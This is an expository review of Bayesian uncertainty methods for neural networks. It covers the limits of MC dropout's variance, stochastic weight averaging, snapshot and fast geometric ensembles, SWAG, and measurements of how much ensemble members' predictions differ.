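The proof takes only a few steps. Let aᵢ(x) be the total input to hidden unit i, which is a linear function of x plus a constant. No mask affects it, because dropout acts only after the hidden layer. The network's output is Σ wᵢ ReLU(aᵢ(x)) plus a constant, and only the output weights wᵢ vary from mask to mask. Since dropout switches each unit on or off independently, the variances add up:

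variance(x) = Σ Var(wᵢ) × ReLU(aᵢ(x))²

Each squared term is zero on one side of a boundary and rises as a parabola on the other, so it is convex. A sum of convex functions with non-negative coefficients is convex too.

For example, a network might have two hidden units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and a dropout rate of 0.5. Each unit has an output weight of 2 if the mask keeps it and 0 otherwise, so the weight has mean 1 and variance 1. The mean prediction is |x| and the variance is x². If the training data are at −1 and 1, the standard deviation is 1 at the data and zero midway between them, where there are no data.

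The theorem holds for all weights, so changing the prior, weight decay or optimiser can't remove the restriction. It also holds for every dropout rate, so learning the rate, as concrete dropout does, can't remove it either. The restriction comes from masking each unit independently while the first layer stays fixed. It does not apply to separately trained networks, because their first-layer weights also differ.

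Dropping inputs as well removes the convexity, but the variance at the origin still can't exceed its largest value among any set of points that surround the origin. Dropping inputs also creates a new problem for networks of any depth. Suppose a network has a single input, which dropout removes half the time. Half of the masks then give an output that doesn't depend on the input. Foong and colleagues derive a bound which implies that, if the network's mean predictions at two points differ by 1, its standard deviation must be at least 0.25 at one of them, however much data it is trained on.

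A convex variance can be correct, since exact Bayesian linear regression has one too. Foong and colleagues therefore compared MC dropout with two close approximations to the exact posterior of the same network. One was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples from a posterior accurately but slowly. The other was the Gaussian process that the Bayesian network approaches as its hidden layers become infinitely wide. On data in two clusters, these approximations gave almost identical results, with much more uncertainty between the clusters than at them. MC dropout's uncertainty was as low between the clusters as at them.

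Most networks in use have more than one hidden layer, and this restriction does not apply to them. Foong and colleagues prove that, with two hidden layers and no dropout on the inputs, MC dropout can approximate any continuous mean function and any continuous variance function at the same time. Their construction uses two units in the second hidden layer that both compute the same non-negative function v(x) but have output weights of 1 and −1. If the mask keeps both units or neither, their contributions cancel. If it keeps only one, the output changes by v(x) or −v(x). At a dropout rate of 0.5, the pair leaves the mean unchanged and adds a variance of v(x)²/2. The first hidden layer can give v(x) almost any shape, including a hump between the clusters. Many other units each contribute a small part of the mean prediction, which keeps the variance they add small.

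The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. To test whether it does, Foong and colleagues trained networks with one to ten hidden layers of 50 units at a dropout rate of 0.05. At 300 points on the line through both clusters, they divided the standard deviation of the Gaussian process by that of MC dropout, so a ratio of 1 would be a perfect match. Between the clusters, the ratio was often around 10, so MC dropout was far too confident there. At the clusters, the ratio was somewhat below 1. More layers did not help. The weight decay followed the Bayesian derivation, so a wrongly chosen penalty can't explain the failure. Tests with three hidden layers and five-dimensional inputs gave similar results.

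Foong and colleagues also tested whether training had merely failed to reach a good solution. They first fitted a two-layer network directly to the mean and variance of the Gaussian process, so that it started with high uncertainty between the clusters. They then gradually switched to the ordinary dropout objective and continued training, and the uncertainty between the clusters disappeared. The objective therefore seems at least partly responsible, since training on it moved the network away from weights that gave a sensible spread.

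They also measured the practical effect in active learning, where a model is used to choose which examples to label. The dataset had 11,934 examples describing ship engines, each with 14 input variables. They started each model with five labelled examples and added 50 more, one at a time, always choosing the one with the highest predicted variance. The table compares the resulting root-mean-square errors with those from choosing examples at random. A model that always predicted zero would have an error of about 1.

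| Hidden layers | Gaussian process, chosen by variance | Gaussian process, random | MC dropout, chosen by variance | MC dropout, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

For the Gaussian process, choosing examples by variance cut the error by about two thirds. For MC dropout with one hidden layer, it tripled the error, and in deeper networks it made little difference. The one-layer network kept choosing examples close to ones already labelled, because its variance did not fall around them. Osband's lemma would lead one to expect this. But Foong and colleagues picked this dataset because they had seen active learning fail on it, and note that earlier studies often found active learning with approximate Bayesian networks better than random choice.

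### One set of weights behind every mask

A posterior over a network's weights can have several separate peaks if quite different weights fit the data about equally well. MC dropout's distribution also consists of many separate points, one for each mask, but Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that these are an artefact of the method. Every point is a copy of a single weight vector with some entries set to zero. If training gives two weights the values 3 and 4, the only possible points are (3, 4), (3, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 0). No mask could produce (−3, 4), even if it fitted the data just as well.

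Their example is a curve made by adding ten smooth bumps with evenly spaced centres. They drew the height of each bump at random and generated noisy observations of the curve. In this model, the exact posterior over the ten heights is a Gaussian with one peak. MC dropout instead gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible curves, none of which is the true curve, so it assigns the true curve zero probability. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the MC dropout distribution from the exact posterior is infinite, compared with 0.8 to 4.2 for several Gaussian approximations.

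Giving the true curve zero probability is a weaker criticism than it sounds, because it would almost certainly apply to a deep ensemble too. An ensemble of five networks is only five points in weight space, and if none of them matches the true curve, its divergence is also infinite. Foong and colleagues argue that, for nearly all tasks, a distribution over weights matters only through its predictions. The 1,024 curves could still be a useful guide to what the network does not know if they differed most where observations were scarce.

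The more serious problem is that nothing in the method makes the spread larger where observations are scarce. Removing a large bump changes the curve around its centre more than removing a small one does, however many observations are near either. As with the four hidden units earlier, the spread depends on the size of the contributions fitted in training.

*Predicting the Kinematics of the Cold Circumgalactic Medium from its Morphology* (2026) applies MC dropout to a network that predicts the motion of gas around galaxies, and it interprets the spread as epistemic uncertainty. The spread increased with the brightness of the hydrogen emission in each pixel. Bright regions may be harder to predict, but larger activations in the network could also produce this pattern. The paper cautions that MC dropout is an imperfect estimator that depends significantly on the dropout rate.

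Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest interpreting MC dropout as a different Bayesian model, in which every weight has a switch that is on with some prior probability. A full Bayesian treatment would use the data to update each switch's probability, so a weight that was clearly needed to fit the data would almost always be on. MC dropout instead finds a single best value for each weight and keeps drawing the switches from the prior. Concrete dropout partly addresses this by learning a dropout rate for each layer, but it gives every unit in a layer the same rate, whether or not the data support that unit.

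### A test with known gaps

Djupskås and colleagues tested MC dropout on problems where they knew the true function and chose the gaps in the data. Their one-dimensional function was a sine wave plus a random quadratic curve. They drew 15, 50 or 150 noisy training points between −1.3 and 1.3, with none between −0.5 and 0.5. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units and a dropout rate of 0.15. For comparison, they fitted a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network whose posterior they sampled directly.

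The 95% confidence band from MC dropout had nearly the same width everywhere, while the bands from both comparison models widened in the gap where there were no data. Noisier data widened the dropout band, but it was still no wider in the gap than elsewhere. In a two-dimensional version, all the training points lay outside a circle. The Gaussian process had a high variance inside the circle, while MC dropout had the same variance everywhere, even though its errors inside the circle were large.

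These were small networks on artificial regression problems, mostly with one dropout rate. The Bayesian network used tanh units and the dropout network used ReLU, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropout. Djupskås and colleagues also kept the weight decay fixed as they added data, contrary to the Bayesian derivation, although Foong and colleagues found a similar failure with the prescribed weight decay. Gal and Ghahramani's test on solar irradiance did show a larger spread inside the gaps, so the spread isn't always flat. Djupskås and colleagues say that fully rejecting the method would require further experiments.

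Djupskås and colleagues also trained the dropout network from different random seeds, and the fitted curves varied considerably. Over 100 seeds, the mean squared error averaged 0.38, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Each network's own band stayed roughly flat, but when they combined predictions from several seeds, the band widened in the gap and beyond the data, much as the Bayesian models' bands did.

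The variance of the combined predictions has two parts:

total variance = average variance across masks + variance between the networks' mean predictions

The variance across masks was about the same everywhere, so the widening came from differences between the networks, which were largest where data were scarce. Combining networks trained without dropout gave a shape even closer to that of the Bayesian models. In this test, it was training several networks, which MC dropout is meant to avoid, that revealed where the data ran out.

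## What do stochastic weight averaging and its sampling extensions take from one training run?

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) and related methods use variety that arises during training, whereas MC dropout gets its variety by switching off parts of a finished network. Each training step changes the weights based on a small random batch of examples, and the learning rate scales the change. Training normally ends with a falling learning rate, so the weights settle near one point. If the learning rate stays high, the weights keep moving between fairly good networks, and the user can save some of these as checkpoints. SWA and SWAG work with the checkpoints' weights, while snapshot ensembles and fast geometric ensembling average the checkpoints' predictions.

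### The averaged network

The idea of averaging weights during training dates from the 1980s, but Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, showed that it works well for neural networks if the learning rate stays high. They usually train a network normally for about 75% of the usual time and then do the following:

1. Continue training with a constant, fairly high learning rate, or with one that repeatedly falls and jumps back up.
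2. Save the weights after every epoch (one pass through the training set). If the learning rate is cyclical, save them each time it reaches its minimum.
3. Add each checkpoint w to a running average of the n networks so far: w_SWA ← (n · w_SWA + w)/(n + 1).
4. At the end, recompute the batch-normalisation statistics with one more pass through the training data.

Many networks need the last step because they contain batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network using their mean and standard deviation on the training data. The averaged network has not processed any data, so it lacks these statistics. Apart from this pass, SWA needs memory for one extra copy of the weights and a little compute to update it once per epoch.

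In the original experiments, SWA improved accuracy modestly but consistently. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it raised the accuracy of a 164-layer residual network from 78.5% to 79.8% with the same number of epochs, and to 80.4% with 50% more epochs. On ImageNet, ten extra epochs with SWA raised the accuracy of a 50-layer residual network from 76.2% to 77.0%. Izmailov and colleagues also trained a network on CIFAR-100 with a constant learning rate throughout. Its individual checkpoints were only about 65% accurate, but averaging their weights produced a network that was 81.7% accurate.

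A simple model explains how the average can be so much better than the checkpoints. Suppose the checkpoints are independent draws from a Gaussian centred on a good set of weights, with variance 1 in each of d dimensions. When d is large, almost every draw lies about √d from the centre. The average of k draws lies about √(d/k) away, so averaging 25 checkpoints would reduce the distance to a fifth. Real checkpoints are correlated, so the reduction is smaller.

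Izmailov and colleagues found that SWA's solution lay in the same basin as the solution from ordinary training, but in a flatter part. It had slightly higher training loss but lower test error. They suggest that flatness helps because test error and training loss reach their minimums in slightly different places, so a central point is safer than one near a steep edge. Other researchers dispute whether any existing measure of flatness can by itself explain how well a network does on new data.

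### Averaging weights and averaging predictions

SWA produces a single network, so its Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero on every input. Its prediction can still be uncertain, with probability spread over several classes, but that spread doesn't show whether other networks that fit the data would predict something else.

The single prediction is nevertheless close to the average of the checkpoints' predictions, if the checkpoints are close together. Let f(w) be a network's output on some input, such as the probability of one class. Let w̄ be the average of the checkpoints, and let Δᵢ = wᵢ − w̄ be the deviation of checkpoint i. For small deviations, a Taylor expansion gives

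f(wᵢ) = f(w̄) + ∇f(w̄) · Δᵢ + terms of order ‖Δᵢ‖²

The deviations sum to zero, so averaging over the checkpoints removes the middle term. The average prediction therefore differs from f(w̄) only by second-order terms. Two checkpoints' predictions usually differ by much more, because their difference is ∇f(w̄) · (Δᵢ − Δⱼ) plus second-order terms.

In a network with one weight w and output f(w) = w², checkpoints at w = 0.9 and 1.1 predict 0.81 and 1.21, which average 1.01. The average weight, 1, predicts 1.00. Averaging the weights causes an error of 0.01, while the checkpoints' predictions differ by 0.40. With checkpoints at 0.95 and 1.05, that difference halves to 0.20, but the error falls to a quarter, 0.0025. Averaging the weights thus nearly preserves the mean of the predictions but loses their spread.

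Izmailov and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-100 with networks saved every few epochs from a single run. The class probabilities of consecutive networks differed by 0.126 on average, measured as the length of the difference vector, while those of the SWA network differed from the ensemble's averaged predictions by 0.079. Consecutive networks predicted the same class for at most 87.3% of the test images, whereas the SWA network and the ensemble agreed on 95.3%. SWA is therefore a useful substitute for averaging predictions, but the second-order terms are not negligible in a real network, since 0.079 is almost two thirds of 0.126.

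The approximation fails if the networks are far apart. With f(w) = w², weights of −1 and 1 both predict 1, but their average, 0, predicts 0. Something similar happens with separately trained networks, because their hidden units have no common order. Averaging their weights can combine a unit that detects one feature with a unit that detects another, and the result may detect neither. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) measured the test error along the straight line between the weights of pairs of separately trained networks. For VGG-16, the error on CIFAR-10 reached 90% at the midpoint, no better than guessing among ten classes. For two residual designs, the highest errors were 80% and 66%. Averaging the two networks' predictions avoids this problem.

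### Keeping several networks from one run

The simplest way to retain the spread is to keep the checkpoints and average their predictions. Huang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Snapshot Ensembles*, divide the normal training time into M cycles. In each cycle, the learning rate falls from a high starting value α₀ almost to zero:

α = (α₀/2) × [cos(πs/C) + 1]

where s is the number of steps since the cycle began and C is its length. They save a network at the end of each cycle, when it has settled, and then return to α₀, which pushes the weights away again. A run of 300 epochs, for example, gives six networks after 50 epochs each.

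Huang and colleagues tested whether the cycles matter by comparing this method with two other ways of using the same training time. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-100 for two sizes of DenseNet, an image-recognition network.

| Method | 40 layers | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 24.42% | 19.25% |
| Six checkpoints from a run without cycles | 24.63% | 19.30% |
| Six networks from new random weights, each with a sixth of the training | 22.51% | 18.38% |
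| Snapshot ensemble, α₀ = 0.2 | 21.93% | 17.41% |

Checkpoints from an ordinary run gave no improvement on these networks. The early ones were inaccurate, and the late ones, saved after the learning rate had dropped, made highly correlated predictions. Six separate networks, each trained briefly, worked better, but the larger network was hard to train from scratch in 50 epochs. Snapshots avoid this because each cycle starts from the previous network. Cycles can still be too short. On ImageNet, the error fell from 24.0% to 23.3% with two cycles of 45 epochs but hardly improved with three cycles of 30.

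Whether snapshots share a basin is disputed. Gillis and Trappenberg write that they typically do, because they come from one training trajectory. But when Huang and colleagues measured test error along straight lines between the last snapshot and earlier ones, it rose in the middle for most pairs. When they trained without learning rate cycles, the last few checkpoints did appear to share a minimum. Whether snapshots share a basin probably depends on the learning rate at each restart. Restarting at 0.2 usually gave better ensembles than restarting at 0.1, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the higher rate makes the snapshots more diverse.

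Fast geometric ensembling (FGE) looks for usefully different networks that are close to one another. Garipov and colleagues studied curved low-loss paths between separately trained networks, and combined the network at one end of a path with another network along it. When the second network was at least 40% of the way along, the pair was as accurate as an ensemble of the networks at the two ends. This suggested that an ensemble's members can be closer together than separately trained networks are.

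FGE therefore uses ordinary training for about 80% of the time, then raises and lowers the learning rate in short cycles of two to four epochs, saving a network each time the rate reaches its lowest point. Consecutive networks were about 7 units apart in weight space, compared with about 40 in snapshot ensembles. When each method had the training time of one network, the CIFAR-100 error of a 164-layer residual network was 21.5% with ordinary training, 20.9% with a snapshot ensemble and 20.2% with FGE. The individual FGE networks were slightly less accurate than a fully trained one, and they disagreed with each other less often than separately trained networks do.

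The FGE ensemble of six networks reached 79.84% accuracy, while SWA reached 79.77% on the same task with a single network and the same training time. The gap was larger on a wider residual network, where FGE reached 82.27% and SWA 81.46%. Keeping the separate networks may therefore add little accuracy over averaging their weights, while multiplying the compute needed for prediction. Seeing where their predictions disagree would be a stronger reason to keep them, but these comparisons measured only accuracy.

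### SWAG

*A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019) introduced SWAG, which uses a Gaussian over the network's weights. The mean of the Gaussian is the SWA solution, θ_SWA. Its covariance, which describes how the weights vary around the mean, has two parts.

The diagonal part contains the variance of each weight on its own. SWAG keeps a running average of the squared weights and subtracts the square of their mean:

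Σ_diag = mean(θ²) − θ_SWA²

In the one-weight example, the checkpoints 0.9 and 1.1 have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1.01 − 1 = 0.01. SWAG samples weights from a Gaussian with this mean and variance. Squaring the sampled weights gives predictions with a mean of 1.01 and a standard deviation of about 0.20, which match those of the original predictions, 0.81 and 1.21, and so restores the spread that SWA discards.

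With more than one weight, the diagonal part alone can misstate how much predictions vary. Suppose a network's output is the sum of two weights, and its checkpoints are (0.9, 1.1) and (1.1, 0.9). Every checkpoint predicts 2, but sampling the two weights independently, each with a variance of 0.01, gives predictions with a standard deviation of about 0.14.

The full covariance would prevent this, but for a network with ten million weights it has 10¹⁴ entries. SWAG instead keeps the last K checkpoints' deviations from the running average, as the columns of a matrix D̂. These give a low-rank covariance, which varies in at most K directions:

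Σ_low-rank = D̂D̂ᵀ/(K − 1)

SWAG adds the two parts and halves the result, since each already contains the variance of the weights. In the two-weight example, the low-rank part adds no variation to the sum of the weights, and halving the diagonal part only partly corrects the standard deviation, reducing it from 0.14 to 0.10.

To sample a network, one draws a vector z₁ with a standard normal number for every weight, and a vector z₂ with K such numbers. The sampled weights are then

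θ̃ = θ_SWA + (1/√2) Σ_diag^(1/2) z₁ + (1/√(2(K − 1))) D̂ z₂

Maddox and colleagues use K = 20. With the mean and the average of the squares, this requires storing 22 vectors the size of the network, more than four times the storage of a five-network deep ensemble. But the vectors need not be in the graphics processor's memory.

Prediction works as follows:

1. Sample a set of weights θ̃.
2. Recompute the batch-normalisation statistics for these weights on training data.
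3. Run the network and record its class probabilities.
4. Repeat, typically 30 times, and average the probabilities.

The second step makes SWAG less convenient than MC dropout. Skipping it made the log-likelihood substantially worse. On ImageNet, Maddox and colleagues used only a random 10% of the training data for this step. A user can avoid repeating it for every new input by saving all 30 sampled networks, but this takes more storage. In one test, about three samples were enough to match SWA's log-likelihood, but stable accuracy required about 30.

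### SWAG against dropout, SWA and temperature scaling

Maddox and colleagues compared SWAG with several similar or less computationally demanding methods. One was temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw class scores by a single number, chosen on held-out data, before turning them into probabilities. A number above 1 makes every prediction less confident without changing the predicted class. For MC dropout, they added dropout before every weight layer, chose the dropout rate on held-out data and averaged the predictions from 30 passes.

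The table gives negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better. The last row is for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on STL-10, which has similar classes but a different distribution of images. The dropout column combines MC dropout with SWA.

| Test data and network | Ordinary training | SWA | SWA with MC dropout | SWA with temperature scaling | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.129 | 0.108 | 0.109 | 0.106 | 0.112 |
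| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 1.731 | 1.278 | 1.187 | 1.039 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 0.796 | 0.668 | 0.650 | 0.613 | 0.608 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 0.872 | 0.868 | – | 0.823 | 0.821 |
| STL-10, Wide ResNet | 1.131 | 1.005 | 0.991 | 0.971 | 0.871 |

SWAG did better than MC dropout in most of these tests, but slightly worse on CIFAR-10 with the Wide ResNet. Sampling did not improve accuracy over SWA. On CIFAR-100, the Wide ResNet was 80.8% accurate after ordinary training, 82.4% with SWA and 82.2% with SWAG. SWAG's gain in log-likelihood over SWA therefore came from better predicted probabilities.

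Temperature scaling is the most informative comparison because it works on a single network, so it has no members that could disagree. It still achieved 91% of SWAG's improvement over SWA with the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, 96% on ImageNet, and 73% with VGG-16. Most of SWAG's benefit on familiar images therefore seems to come from making overconfident predictions less confident, which does not require knowing where networks disagree. Temperature scaling also gave a lower calibration error than SWAG with both ImageNet networks.

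On STL-10, temperature scaling achieved only about a quarter of SWAG's improvement. A temperature chosen on familiar images is evidently too low for unfamiliar ones. SWAG's samples may have differed more on the new images, as an ensemble's members should. But lowering confidence more on every image would also have helped there, and we can't tell from the log-likelihood which explanation is right.

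Maddox and colleagues also trained networks on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and compared the entropy of their predictions on those classes and on the other five. The score measures how far apart the two entropy distributions are, so higher is better. SWAG scored 3.31, slightly above a single ordinarily trained network at 3.14. MC dropout scored 3.04 and SWA 1.68. The test used the entropy of the averaged prediction, which mixes disagreement between samples with the uncertainty within each sample's prediction.

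Later work supports the main result for a single training run. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) trained 30 networks for each of several combinations of network design and dataset, covering images, text and molecules, and ranked five methods by log-likelihood. SWAG had an average rank of 1.4, SWA 3.5 and ordinary training 4.6, but SWAG's advantage disappeared in large ensembles.

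### What the Gaussian fits

SWAG's theoretical justification comes from Stephan Mandt and colleagues, who showed that, under strong assumptions, training with a constant learning rate samples from a Gaussian approximation to the Bayesian posterior. Maddox and colleagues tested this on real networks.

They first compared the Gaussian with the loss surface, which corresponds to the posterior for a network trained with weight decay. For a residual network on CIFAR-100, they measured the loss along the directions in which the fitted Gaussian varied most. The loss rose more slowly in directions where the Gaussian was wider, as it should if the Gaussian fits. In planes spanned by pairs of these directions, the loss contours also aligned well with the Gaussian. Other networks gave similar results.

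This is good evidence that the checkpoints contain information about the shape of the surrounding basin. But the Gaussian's low-rank part covers at most 20 directions in a space with millions, and Maddox and colleagues expect SWAG to underestimate the variance in a randomly chosen direction. The plots also don't cover other basins, and they show the training loss, which doesn't determine how much the sampled networks' predictions differ on unfamiliar inputs. Gillis and Trappenberg think SWAG's ability to detect unfamiliar inputs is limited because it samples from a single region of the posterior.

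The second test checked the theory's assumptions, and several did not hold. The theory requires the loss to curve upwards in every direction around the solution. In a trained residual network, the smallest curvature was −272 and the largest 3,580, so the loss curved downwards in some directions. The theory also gives the learning rate at which the spread of the checkpoints matches the posterior. For these networks, that rate was at least ten times too large to use in practice.

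The width of SWAG's Gaussian therefore depends on a learning rate that the user chooses for other reasons, much as the spread of MC dropout depends on the dropout rate. In the theory's formula, the correct learning rate is inversely proportional to the number of training examples. Duplicating every example while keeping the same learning rate and batch size would leave the random batches much the same, so the checkpoints would be scattered about as widely, but an exact posterior would become narrower. Osband and colleagues found essentially the same problem in dropout with a fixed rate. Maddox and colleagues suggest choosing the learning rate by the log-likelihood on held-out data, which could correct the overall width but not how it varies across inputs.

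SWAG can also fail on very small datasets. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026) reports that with 30 training examples, SWAG ran successfully in only 58% to 88% of attempts, depending on the dataset, compared with at least 94% with 200 or more examples. With few examples, the weights wandered instead of staying near a minimum, which inflated the variance. The size of that variance reflected unstable training, although high variance is appropriate when data are scarce.

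### What weight averaging is used for now

Most current work on weight averaging has little to do with uncertainty. In *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025) tested whether averaging shortens training, improves the final network and can replace the usual reduction of the learning rate. They ran the tests on seven large tasks, including speech recognition, translation and medical image reconstruction. Their two simple schemes were an average over a moving window of recent checkpoints and a running average that gives older weights less and less influence.

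On average, both schemes reached a fixed target score in 78% of the usual number of steps, and Ajroldi and colleagues estimate that they cut computing time by about 15% over all the tasks. When the number of steps was fixed, averaging matched or slightly improved the final scores, but the gain was clear only in translation. A window of about 1% of the training run generally worked best. Longer windows included outdated weights.

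The speed-up occurs because averaging, like lowering the learning rate, reduces the random movement of the weights. In the middle of a long run, the averaged network performed about as well as one from a shorter run whose learning rate had already fallen. When the learning rate fell to zero by the end, little movement was left to average out, and averaging gave almost no benefit. On most tasks, however, averaging without lowering the learning rate gave worse final networks than lowering it.

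The learning rate at the time checkpoints are saved may also explain a disagreement about whether high learning rates increase the gains from averaging. *Trajectory Soup* (2026), which combines averages from several branches of a training run, cites Sanyal and colleagues' earlier finding that averaging helps language models more at high learning rates. Ajroldi and colleagues found no such effect, but they varied the peak learning rate while still reducing it to zero.

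An experiment with small language models in *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining* (Ousherovitch and Wang, 2026) supports this. The best mixture of the final weights and the average of recent checkpoints gave the average a 40% share. The average alone did worse than the final weights because the older checkpoints had less training. Raising the final learning rate from 5% to 15% of its peak made the final weights worse but the mixture better, so the best learning rate schedule depends on whether one intends to average.

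Language-model developers often call checkpoint averaging "model merging", as *ScheduleFree+* (2026) notes. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (Nishida, Isonuma and Oda, 2025) compared checkpoint averaging with majority voting among the same checkpoints, for language models with up to 13 billion weights. Both methods made test scores fluctuate less from one checkpoint to the next. Averaging tended to raise the scores more, and it needs only one pass per prediction, while voting among 20 checkpoints needs 20. Voting keeps the checkpoints' separate answers, which could show where they disagree, but Nishida and colleagues used it only to steady the scores.

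## How different are the predictions when they are measured?

Fort and colleagues compared separately trained networks with networks taken from a single training run. They measured how much the networks' predictions differed and how far apart their weights were. Other researchers have since applied similar measures to MC dropout and several other substitutes for an ensemble.

### The networks and the samples

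Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10. Fort and colleagues trained two plain convolutional networks, SmallCNN and MediumCNN, which reached 64% and 71% test accuracy, and a 20-layer residual network, which reached 90%. They trained the two plain networks with a dropout rate of 0.1. They repeated some comparisons on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet, where they used a 50-layer residual network.

They took some networks from checkpoints saved during a run. They also sampled around a finished network in four ways:

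- For dropout, they applied random masks to the trained network, choosing a new dropout rate at random each time.
- For the diagonal Gaussian, they computed the mean and variance of each weight over the last part of training, then sampled every weight independently.
- For the low-rank Gaussian, they found the main directions in which the weights had recently varied and sampled only along those.
- For random directions, they picked a direction in weight space at random and moved various distances along it.

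The diagonal Gaussian resembles SWAG without its low-rank part. For comparison, they trained further networks from new random weights.

### Distance in weights and distance in predictions

Fort and colleagues compared weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two weight vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Checkpoints from one run of SmallCNN had largely similar weights and predictions. Separately trained networks had weights almost exactly at right angles, and their predictions differed much more. No pair of separate runs was noticeably closer than any other.

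They also mapped the networks in two dimensions, placing those with similar predictions close together. Each training run followed its own path and ended far from the others, while all four kinds of samples stayed near the run they came from. Such maps can distort distances, but direct counts of disagreement showed the same pattern. Some samples were quite far from the original network in weight space but still made nearly the same predictions.

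Another experiment followed a curved low-loss path between two separately trained networks. Accuracy stayed fairly constant along the path, but the predictions changed from resembling one network's to resembling the other's.

When Fort and colleagues varied the starting weights and the order of the data one at a time, each change produced different predictions, but the starting weights had the larger effect. This is a disadvantage for any method that takes all its members from one run, since those members share their starting weights. The effect of shuffling the data was larger at higher learning rates.

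### Diversity against accuracy

A network can disagree with another because it is less accurate. One that guesses at random among ten classes disagrees with any reference network on 90% of images, but it would be useless in an ensemble. Fort and colleagues therefore plotted each sampled network's diversity against its accuracy. They measured diversity as the fraction of images on which the sample disagreed with the original network, divided by the sample's error rate. The guessing network scores 0.9/0.9 = 1, and a sample that is 90% accurate gets the same score by disagreeing on only 10% of images.

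They added two idealised curves to the plot. Let a\* be the accuracy of the reference network, a the accuracy of the sample and C the number of classes. If the two networks make independent errors, their disagreement is

d = a\*(1 − a) + (1 − a\*)a + (1 − a\*)(1 − a)(C − 2)/(C − 1)

The first two terms count the images that only one network classifies correctly. The last term counts the images on which both networks are wrong but predict different classes.

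The lower curve describes a perturbed copy of the reference network. On each image, with probability p, the copy replaces the reference network's class with another one chosen at random. Its accuracy is then a\*(1 − p) + (1 − a\*)p/(C − 1). Its disagreement with the reference is p, so solving for p gives

d = (C − 1)(a\* − a)/(Ca\* − 1)

With ten classes, a reference accuracy of 0.90 and a sample accuracy of 0.85, independent errors give a disagreement of 0.135 + 0.085 + 0.013 = 0.233. A perturbed copy gives 9 × 0.05/8 = 0.056. Dividing by the sample's error rate of 0.15 gives 1.56 for independent errors and 0.38 for the copy. A sample that is five percentage points less accurate than the reference must disagree with it on at least 5% of images, so almost all of the copy's disagreement comes from its lost accuracy.

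The curves are not strict bounds, because two networks that never misclassified the same image would disagree on 25% of images here, slightly more than two networks with independent errors would.

In all the plots, separately trained networks combined accuracy and diversity better than any of the four kinds of samples. This gap was larger on harder problems and with more powerful networks. The samples became more diverse mainly as they became less accurate. On CIFAR-100, a perturbed copy fitted the samples better if its wrong predictions changed more readily than its correct ones, so the samples' disagreement carried some information about which predictions were doubtful.

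Fort and colleagues' plot is weaker evidence about MC dropout than about the other methods. They varied the dropout rate after training, so their dropout samples mostly show the effect of changing the rate. MC dropout normally uses one rate, often the one from training. The plot also compares each sample with the unmasked network, but an MC dropout ensemble depends on how much the masked networks differ from one another.

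Even the separately trained networks fell well short of the curve for independent errors. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers on the same data with different starting weights or a different data order. They found that the test error was typically 1 to 1.3 times the rate at which the two networks disagreed. Two networks with 10% error would therefore disagree on about 8% to 10% of images, compared with 19% if their errors were independent. Separately trained networks evidently misclassify many of the same images.

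Jiang and colleagues proved that if the ensemble is calibrated, the rate at which two networks disagree equals the error rate, on average over training runs. Suppose 80% of all possible training runs predict "cat" on some group of images and 20% predict "dog". If the ensemble is calibrated, 80% of those images show cats and 20% show dogs. A randomly chosen network is then wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, and two randomly chosen networks disagree with the same probability.

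Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, warn that an ensemble's calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, so the rule may fail on the inputs where users most want to estimate the error.

### Unfamiliar and corrupted images

Fort and colleagues drew five members with each method and used the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) to measure how much the members' predictions differed from one another. The table gives the results for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

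| Source of the five members | JSD on SVHN | Relative to separate runs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training runs | 0.384 | 100% |
| Random directions | 0.155 | 40% |
| Checkpoints from one run | 0.153 | 40% |
| Low-rank Gaussian | 0.087 | 23% |
| Diagonal Gaussian | 0.034 | 9% |

No figure is given for dropout. On CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 test images with added noise, blur and other corruptions, separate runs again had the highest JSD, by a wider margin than on clean images.

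The low figures for the two Gaussians may not apply to SWAG, which keeps the learning rate high. Fort and colleagues normally halved the rate every ten epochs, so their Gaussians may have been narrower than SWAG's.

Fort and colleagues also tested whether local sampling adds anything to an ensemble. They trained several MediumCNN networks, drew ten samples around each and averaged all the predictions. To keep the samples reasonably accurate, they discarded any with validation accuracy below 65%. Combining separate runs with local sampling did better than either alone, on both clean and corrupted images, but the separate runs contributed more. Local sampling also helped on ImageNet, where random directions worked best. The gains were relatively smaller when the individual networks were better trained.

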